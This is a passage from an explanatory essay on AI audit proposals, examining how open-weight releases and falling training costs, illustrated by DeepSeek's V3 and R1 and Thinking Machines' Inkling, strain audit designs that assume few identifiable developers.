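# Open-weight AI and audits designed for a small number of developers

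## How AI audits work and why they assume few developers

In an AI audit, independent examiners gather evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and report it to people with a stake in the result. Governments, academics and AI companies have called for such audits of large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Most current audit designs suit a world in which a few identifiable companies build the capable models and run them on their own servers. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, alter and run, and cheaper training lets more organisations build capable models. How much of an audit is still possible under these conditions depends on what auditors need at each step and who can provide it.

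### Weights, fine-tuning and kinds of release

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An algorithm sets the weights during training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions or polite refusals of dangerous requests. It costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs. It also changes the weights, so the result is, strictly speaking, a different model.

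Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, merge it with another model or compress it to fit a smaller computer, which produces a derivative model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to a service the developer controls, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program query another). The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, but often keeps the training data and code private. "Open-source" is a stronger term that means a free licence plus enough of the data and code for others to study and rebuild the model, though people often use it loosely for anything downloadable. The EU AI Act has its own, narrower legal test for the term. Auditors can use the weights to test what a model does, but not to find out what went into it or what its makers knew when they released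 it.

How a model is released also determines which safeguards come with it. Developers train some protections into the weights, such as refusing to help with weapons. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, limits on use, and staff who close abusive accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of those filters and can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

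### A blueprint in three layers

Research on auditing algorithms goes back to about 2014, and for years auditors mostly examined systems with one job, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. The auditor of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for and whom it might harm. A general language model has no single job, and the company that trains it often has little idea what others will build on it. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit for such models, which outside parties would carry out in coordination. The proposal draws on a review of 126 documents on existing audit methods and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. The paper bases its case for the design on established practice and does not include a trial of the whole procedure on an actual developer.

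A governance audit examines whether the organisation developing a model has management and quality controls that could catch the risks specific to language models. Auditors assemble an audit trail, a dated record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. They also record who in the company is responsible for what, so that someone can be held accountable for a later failure. Very little of this is visible from outside, so Mökander and colleagues call for the highest level of access on a scale from earlier work by Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven. At that level, auditors can enter facilities, read internal documents, interview staff and inspect the training data and objectives under nondisclosure agreements. The company's directors receive the full report, which usually stays private. Regulators and firms that build on the model receive extracts.

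A model audit tests the model itself, after pre-training and before release. This is difficult because nobody yet knows how the model will be used. "Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" recommends testing characteristics that bear on real harms, that existing tools can measure, and that carry over predictably into whatever others build. Its four examples are performance across many tasks, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, the difficulty of extracting private training data, and truthfulness. An auditor might measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and report a percentage. The paper adds that even a strong score would not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. Model auditors need the middle level of access. They must be able to manipulate the model's parameters and examine its training data and learning procedure,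 but they don't need to see how the company is run.

In an application audit, auditors check that a finished product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the developer intended for the underlying model. They also study the product's effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. The lowest level of access is usually enough. Auditors can query the product as a customer would and read what its makers have published, though some cases also require the input data. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every provider that designs and disseminates large language models, but would use application audits more selectively.

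Each layer of auditing relies on information from the others. Suppose a firm builds a tool for summarising patients' records on top of another company's model. The application auditor needs to know whether the model's developer ruled out medical use, which the governance audit required the developer to document. The auditor also needs the model audit's findings on how often the model states falsehoods. Once hospitals use the tool, logs of its output go back to the developer, who should use them to revise the model and its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditors check that the developer has a procedure for taking such logs into account. Almost all of these handovers pass through the developer, and if any of them fails, the remaining audits lose much of their value.

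### The authors' two caveats

Mökander and colleagues write in their conclusion that governance audits suit a world in which "only a limited number of actors" can build and release such models. Lower barriers to entry, or a turn to business models based on open-source software, would challenge that state of affairs and could undermine the audit design. A year later, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) made the point more sharply in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*. They write that if training and release become widely available, "the form of, and potentially the need for," governance models will need to be reconsidered, but neither text proposes a replacement.

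The 2023 paper contains a stronger argument for this caveat than it makes explicit. It considers adding another layer, governance audits of the companies that build applications, but rejects the idea because "many decentralised actors" build on language models and the audits would be hard to implement. By the same reasoning, governance audits of model developers would also become hard to implement if the training of capable models became as dispersed as the building of applications.

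The paper's other caveat is that model audits will be harder to standardise if language models become more fragmented or personalised, because one model will then have many user-specific branches. This seems to refer to personal assistants, but derivatives of open-weight models make the problem worse. A company can at least list the versions of its personalised assistant, whereas nobody has a complete list of the altered copies of an open model. Elsewhere, the paper mentions that people continually retrain open models and upload them again to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, which makes it unclear when and where to require an audit. It argues, fairly, that such difficulties are no reason to give up on auditing, but it doesn't settle when and where audits should be required.

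### Four parts of the few-developer assumption

It helps to split "few developers" into separate claims, because they can fail separately:

- Number: few enough organisations develop capable models that auditors can examine each of them.
- Reach: auditors can identify those organisations and get inside them, by law, by contract or by invitation.
- Control: after release, the developer still decides who may use the model and on what terms, and can change or withdraw it.
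- Sameness: the model that people use is the model that the auditors examined.

Mökander and colleagues state the assumptions about number and sameness in the two caveats. They do not state the assumptions about reach and control, which are inferences from the tools their design relies on.

A governance auditor needs buildings to enter, staff to interview and someone with authority to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The paper goes further and claims that audits of language models require "active collaboration" between provider and auditor. It distinguishes this from adversarial auditing, in which outsiders probe a system without privileged access to expose harms. It also concedes that success depends on responsible actors at each level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it. A developer in a country that bars foreign auditors cannot fill that role, and neither can an anonymous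 group that posts weights online.

The paper's plans for what happens after an audit assume that developers keep some control over their models. Findings about intended use should shape the licences that bind downstream developers, and findings about dangerous capabilities should limit how widely the developer distributes the model. The paper also says providers should demand audits of the applications others build on their models, and suggests making permission to use the model conditional on this. A company that runs a closed model can enforce that condition by cutting off the customer's access. A company that has published its weights can write the same condition into a licence and sue over a breach, but it can't cut off access. Publishing the weights also weakens the feedback loop, because a developer that finds a fault in the logs can fix the next version, but the faulty one stays on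 every machine that already has it. The paper does hold providers responsible for the stages of a product's life "that they do control", so it clearly recognises that control has limits.

The blueprint allows a model to be changed after its audit, and it includes an application layer because other developers adapt models. However, an application auditor who only queries the product may notice bad behaviour but will have a hard time telling whether it comes from the original model, someone's fine-tuning or the surrounding software. Application audits would also be selective under the blueprint, so many altered models would not be audited again after the change.

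Any of the four parts can fail while others hold. When one large company publishes its weights, number and reach still hold, but control and sameness do not. Fifty small companies that each run a closed service strain number, and perhaps reach, but each keeps control of its own model. A single closed laboratory abroad may fail only on reach. Open weights and many developers are therefore separate problems, though they tend to occur together.

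Publishing weights also helps auditors. The middle level on the borrowed scale is access to the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets much of that access without asking permission. They can fine-tune the model, inspect its internals and test it for as long as they like. They still lack the training data and the account of how training went, unless the developer publishes those too. Some developers publish a good deal. Mökander and colleagues single out the notes that Meta's researchers kept while training OPT, an openly released model, as exemplary documentation. Open release can therefore make part of a model audit easier than for a closed model, but the developer still decides how hard a governance audit will be.

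### The premise in current proposals

Later proposals have also assumed that there will be few developers, and some use that assumption in their arguments. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, from aircraft safety to company accounts, to judge who should audit advanced AI. It concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive model evaluations, those that need partial or full access to a model's internals. Public bodies are slow to expand, but the paper argues that the volume of audits might stay low enough for a government to manage, because the market is concentrated and training a leading model is prohibitively expensive. Even so, it estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

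This argument depends on the assumption that there are few developers. Stein and colleagues would have private auditors handle audits that are numerous and need no sensitive information. Their example is radio equipment, which comes in too many varieties for a public body to test each device and has fairly low potential for harm. Their scheme is poorly suited to audits that are both numerous and sensitive, which a growing supply of highly capable models would require. They do foresee a surge in new AI laboratories, and suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on. That would help with the new laboratories but would do little to help audit thousands of derivative models.

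The most detailed current proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, published it in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper proposes that outside experts verify leading companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

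The paper focuses on closed-weight models and says that "only a subset" of its discussion is relevant to open-weight ones. The reasons are sensible. Much of the framework exists to give auditors access they would otherwise lack, and published weights already provide some of that access. The safeguards and internal procedures that an auditor would assess also differ. Still, it is odd that an open-weight model less than a year behind the leaders counts as frontier under the paper's definition of capability but falls mostly outside the audit it describes.

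Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each audit gives. They offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
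| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI and says the most advanced companies should move up to AAL-2 soon. When it was published in January 2026, it described the two higher levels as not yet feasible.

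These figures allow a rough test of the assumption that there are few developers. Fifty AAL-1 audits would cost $15 million to $30 million, which is little for the industry as a whole. But the cost of even one could be a great deal for a small laboratory that gives its model away, and the paper warns that startups unable to afford a basic audit might not launch. Skilled people are scarcer than money. The paper estimates that the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people on it full-time. It suggests that the field could still cover most developers at the lower levels by recruiting from neighbouring professions, but could not immediately meet universal demand at the highest. A larger number of developers would therefore probably not make light audits unworkable, but it would put the deep audits, which are the ones that could catch deliberate deception,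 out of reach.

Brundage and colleagues define developers to include companies that train models from scratch and companies that significantly extend a model's capabilities, for example by further training an existing frontier model. They exclude companies that only deploy what others have built. While the leading models stay closed, hardly anyone outside the original developer can train them further without its consent. Once a frontier model's weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power could become a frontier developer under this definition, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

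The paper gives more attention than the 2023 blueprint to whether an audited system stays the same. It describes "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same weights but changes the filters, instructions or tools around them, so that an earlier finding no longer describes the product. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would keep checking, using statistical signatures to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. Certificates would state the conditions they depend on, and would lapse or drop a grade when something material changes. All of this works if there is one operator to watch. When hundreds of hosts run copies of the same weights, each with its own settings, a certificate could cover the developer's own service but none of the others.

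They warn that if an intruder steals a model's weights, the company's public-facing protections may become irrelevant, because the thief can run the model without them. They therefore treat the security of weights as a central subject of the audit. A developer that publishes its weights deliberately lets others run the model without those protections. It can at least prepare by testing beforehand what malicious users could do with the model, whereas the victim of a theft may have relied on filters that no longer apply.

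AVERI's wider argument depends even more on developers being few and within auditors' reach. In a conversation for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed its case for auditing the organisation rather than the individual model. The reasoning is persuasive for closed developers, because a company may have many models at once, including some that only its staff can use, and a clean report on one can mislead people about the rest. But an organisational audit requires an organisation that will submit to it. Law can help to a limited extent. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already directs developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. However, signing the code is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues list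 Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

Audits already covered developers unevenly when the paper was written. The paper describes open-weight developers and fast followers, such as Meta, Mistral and xAI, as more variable in their dealings with outside assessors than OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports no known third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, and points to laws on both sides that restrict foreign access to data and technology.

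Open-weight developers can still be audited. Brundage and colleagues count the outside review of safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, among the promising early examples. Reviewers saw unpublished drafts of the risk assessment while OpenAI still had a decision to make about the release. A governance audit of an open-weight model is probably most useful at this stage, because the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

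## DeepSeek and the cost of training a capable model

Current audit plans are designed for a small number of developers mainly because a leading model costs so much to train. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of a model called V3 and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. In January 2025 it published R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before answering. Investors sold technology shares, worried that cheap models would threaten the leading American companies. Newer models have long since overtaken V3 and R1, but DeepSeek published enough about how it trained the two to make them a useful test of how far the barriers to entry have fallen.

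### What the $5.6 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, with a cluster of 2,048 chips processing 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) in less than two months. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours. Post-training, the further training that makes a model useful as an assistant, took only 5,000 hours.

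DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component to measure its effect. Because the total is based on a rental price, it also excludes the cost of buying a cluster and paying staff. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back the final run, so any failed attempts would be part of the excluded research. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost table doesn't include that model's training.

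The costs left out of the $5.6 million figure are probably larger than the figure itself. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that AI laboratories use most of the computing they pay for on experiments, even at smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* puts outside estimates of the whole V3 project at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. So $5.6 million is roughly what a team that already had the method, the data and the staff would pay to repeat the final run. DeepSeek published much of its method, which lowers the cost for later developers.

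DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in Nature. They put it at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down. About $202,000 went on R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, over roughly 198 hours on 512 chips. Creating examples for fine-tuning cost $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000. The breakdown omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes clear, though some headlines presented it as the price of the whole model.

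DeepSeek's training costs are hard to compare with those of American companies in dollars. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* cites DeepSeek's figure alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. It is unclear whether Altman meant only final runs. Chip hours make a fairer comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta needed 30.84 million hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3 took about an eleventh of that time, a real saving, though the dollar figure makes it look larger than it was.

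The same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us". The problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips, so at least one serious entrant already faced a barrier other than cost.

### Measuring training in operations

Rents vary, so researchers and lawmakers usually measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For a language model, the standard estimate is:

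training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. For each token, the computer multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: it contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Its pre-training therefore took about:

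6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula leaves out some smaller operations and all post-training, but these omissions hardly matter for V3. The result is also consistent with the chip hours. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between eleven and twelve times the figure for V3. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place V3 above the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold.

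V3's scale soon became ordinary. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters that was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures below for V3 and Kimi K2 come from the formula. The rest are estimates from Epoch AI, which labels those for the two closed models speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
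|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | Open | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 |
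| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 |

Five developers had now published models at V3's scale or slightly above it. DeepSeek states that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's training speed and GPU rental price, that would cost about $15 million. The total is close enough to the 10^25 threshold that post-training or a few trillion more tokens could push the model over it, and nobody outside the company could tell from those published numbers.

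In mid-2026 Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and promised its weights by 27 July. The company did not disclose the number of active parameters at launch, so the formula couldn't be applied. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company said training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for the model's predecessor. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, placed the model close to the best closed ones and credited Moonshot with getting there on "far, far fewer resources", so DeepSeek was not the only developer to achieve such a result.

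### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. V3's mixture-of-experts design is one example. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while they exchanged data.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). Threefold is now a cautious rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. At tenfold, the same reduction would take one year.

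*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a higher estimate. It measures how quickly later developers matched capabilities others had already reached, which is the rate that matters most for the number of developers. One way of averaging the data gave 60-fold a year, though the author expected about 20-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study for a lower range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

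| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of *International AI Safety Report 2026* and of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Worked example | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI's high estimate | 7 months |

These estimates are based on little data. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a trend line. With only a handful of models for each line, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions in compute of anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. The median was about 10-fold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Statistical models use more of the data but need doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. One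 critic calculated that this assumption could put an estimate off by a factor of nine, an objection the Epoch AI essay accepts as potentially devastating.

In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 on the institute's combined capability index, came out eight months later and used about a seventh of the training compute. This is consistent with a tenfold or greater yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but the check is crude because it compares only one pair of models and the compute figure for GPT-5 is a guess.

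A better reason to doubt that small developers get the full rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which traces most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates a long way from these small experiments, but if it is right, rates measured on large models overstate how quickly costs fall for a small group training small ones.

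Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a rise of about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain from software, that would cut the dollar cost of a fixed capability about 14-fold a year. The paper's examples are older but more solid. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models also fell, by 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of benchmark performance.

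Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's training by sending questions to a strong model and training a cheaper model on the answers. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by fine-tuning six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples. On a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI judges that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and leading developers can withhold their best models.

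Whether DeepSeek distilled its rivals' models is in dispute. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected it of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training data came from the web and so included some AI-generated text. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Interconnects argues that distillation explains at most a small part of the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The dispute matters for audits because distillation can transfer some of a closed model's ability to a model that auditors have never examined.

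Spreading training over many sites lowers a different barrier, the need for one large cluster. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results at every step over very fast links. In decentralised training, each site trains a copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those from other sites, so the links between sites can be much slower. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. The method could let several groups pool chips that none of them could assemble alone, and regulators would have no single large data centre to look for. It doesn't reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on one cluster, so its costs don't show how well decentralised training works.

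### Why the leaders stay ahead

The best models are getting more expensive, even as the cost of a given capability falls. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Total spending has grown almost as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers far more than training, so it isn't comparable with V3's $5.6 million, but a newcomer who wanted to lead would have to compete with spending on that scale. Five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

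Pilz and colleagues explain how both trends can hold at once. In their model, developers spend money on computing operations, and more operations produce better performance. Over time, a dollar buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces better performance. This has an *access effect*, because a given performance costs less each year, and a *performance effect*, because a given budget buys more performance each year. A large company reaches a new capability first. Later a mid-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has moved further ahead. The leaders also increase their budgets faster than others and keep some of their algorithms secret. At the rates above, the combined effect of more compute and better software would grow about 50-fold a year for developers at the frontier and 14-fold for a developer whose budget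 stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". This is the best argument for an audit regime built for few developers, because new dangers should appear first in the models of companies that auditors already know. When a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability, there is then time to prepare defences before it spreads to others.

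But many dangers depend on how capable a model is, not on how it ranks against others. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a better one exists. As the access effect brings that level of capability within reach of more developers, auditing only the leaders covers less of the risk. Pilz and colleagues note that performance can also hit a ceiling, beyond which extra capability adds little and followers catch up. In their basic model, people can use only what they train themselves, but they later relax this assumption, because once a company publishes weights, others get the capability without paying for the training. V3 therefore made a capable model somewhat easier to build and removed almost all of the barrier to obtaining one.

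### Counting developers, models and audits

Epoch AI's most recent full list of large models, from mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from twelve developers, and two of the models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reach 10^25. Many of the compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, and these estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. Fine-tuned versions aren't counted separately. Epoch AI's later data adds at least GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which brings the totals to 36 models from thirteen developers, with three models above 10^26. The true numbers are surely higher by now, but Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the closed models of 2026.

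Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would grow from about 30 by the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

None of these counts includes V3, R1 or, on current estimates, V4-Pro. A compute threshold misses efficient models, and it misses more of them every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators must lower the threshold as algorithms improve if they want to keep covering models with the same dangerous capability. At a tenfold efficiency gain each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in two years, below every model in the table above. Each cut brings in more developers, many of them small. The paper warns that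 thresholds would stop working altogether if a consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what this means for auditors. Suppose a governance audit takes 12 person-months per developer each year, an audit of a new model takes 6, and a light check on an important modified copy takes 1. The yearly workload in person-months is then:

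developers × (12 + 6 × releases + releases × copies checked per release)

| Illustrative case | Developers | Releases per developer | Copies checked per release | Person-months | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few closed developers | 5 | 2 | 0 | 120 | 10 |
| More developers, faster releases | 15 | 4 | 0 | 540 | 45 |
| Many closed developers | 50 | 4 | 0 | 1,800 | 150 |
| Many open-weight developers | 50 | 4 | 10 | 3,800 | 317 |

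The audit workload depends on the number of developers multiplied by how often each releases a model, so three times as many developers releasing twice as often create 4.5 times the work. Checking just ten copies of each release then more than doubles that load. Even with fairly light audits, this would occupy most or all of the few hundred specialists whom Brundage and colleagues counted in the whole field.

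### The few-developer assumption after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's case weakened the assumption about number without overturning it. More companies can now train models that are good enough to matter, but few have the resources to train the best ones. The assumption about reach held only in part, because although DeepSeek is an identifiable company with named researchers, foreign auditors had no way to make it cooperate. The assumption about control failed when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which users had downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025. The assumption about sameness also failed, and DeepSeek itself released the first six derivatives.

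The oversight that remained was mostly voluntary or came after the release. Anyone could test the weights, and DeepSeek's technical reports disclosed a good deal. Nature's referees obtained more information from the company, including details about R1's safety and the kinds of data used to train it. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". It had some features of a model audit, since independent experts questioned the developer, which had to answer them to get published. But the reviewed paper appeared eight months after R1's release, too late for any finding to keep the model from the public, and DeepSeek still did not publish the training data.

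## Inkling and the business of giving weights away

DeepSeek's published methods helped a newcomer in the United States. On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in early 2025, released its first model, Inkling, with the full weights. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines reports that the mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". The company also began Inkling's post-training with examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

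Inkling was still expensive to make. Pre-training on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video works out at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU AI Act's threshold. This much computation would cost about $18 million at V3's training speed and chip rental price, and the company also had to pay for staff, experiments and a long stage of trial-and-error training. It then published the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard free licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them.

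### How free weights bring in money

Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that Thinking Machines does not aim to make money from Inkling itself. Its revenue comes from Tinker, a paid service that lets customers fine-tune models with their own data, using computing power supplied by Thinking Machines. One customer, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, uses Tinker to improve AI on financial tasks. Tinker at first offered other companies' open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It trains them with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones. LoRA keeps costs down because many training jobs can share one pool of chips, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*.

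A free model brings customers to a service like this. The investor Tunguz points out in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common* that the weights are free but customers pay for customization. They can test the model before paying, and they can take the fine-tuned version elsewhere if they become unhappy with the service. Few can easily run it themselves, because even a compressed copy of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 processors. Many users will therefore pay someone to host it.

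Thinking Machines may not be the company that makes money from Inkling, however. On the day of release, Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten offered the model through their APIs, and Thinking Machines temporarily halved its price for fine-tuning it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company had raised $2 billion before releasing any model or product. It is therefore too early to tell whether fine-tuning fees can pay for models of this size.

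Other companies profit from open weights differently. Hosting firms rent out models they didn't have to train, and Nvidia sells the chips that everyone in the business needs. Moonshot sells access to its own models and tries to protect that income with its licence. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, an article in a legal technology trade publication, reports that anyone may download and fine-tune Kimi K3, but companies earning large revenues from reselling it as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clause is there for commercial reasons, but it also gives Moonshot a contract with its largest resellers, which it could use to pass on safety conditions. Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require hosting firms to sign such a contract.

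A company can also stop giving its models away. Ghaffary describes how Meta, once the leading open-weight developer, had turned towards closed, paid models by July 2026. The turn was apparently incomplete. In November Thinking Machines compared one of its new models with "Muse Spark Open", which appears to be an open version of Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark. Axios points out that Thinking Machines could also hold back its own later models. An audit regime therefore can't assume that a developer will keep releasing its weights or keep withholding them.

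### What the auditor loses, and what Tinker keeps

The audit design by Mökander and colleagues uses four things a developer has when it runs its own model: terms that limit use, access it can withdraw, logs of user activity, and customers it can require to have their products audited. Inkling makes it possible to see what happens to each when weights are released, because people can download the weights or use the same model through Tinker. For comparison, Thinking Machines also hosts models without releasing their weights, under its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026).

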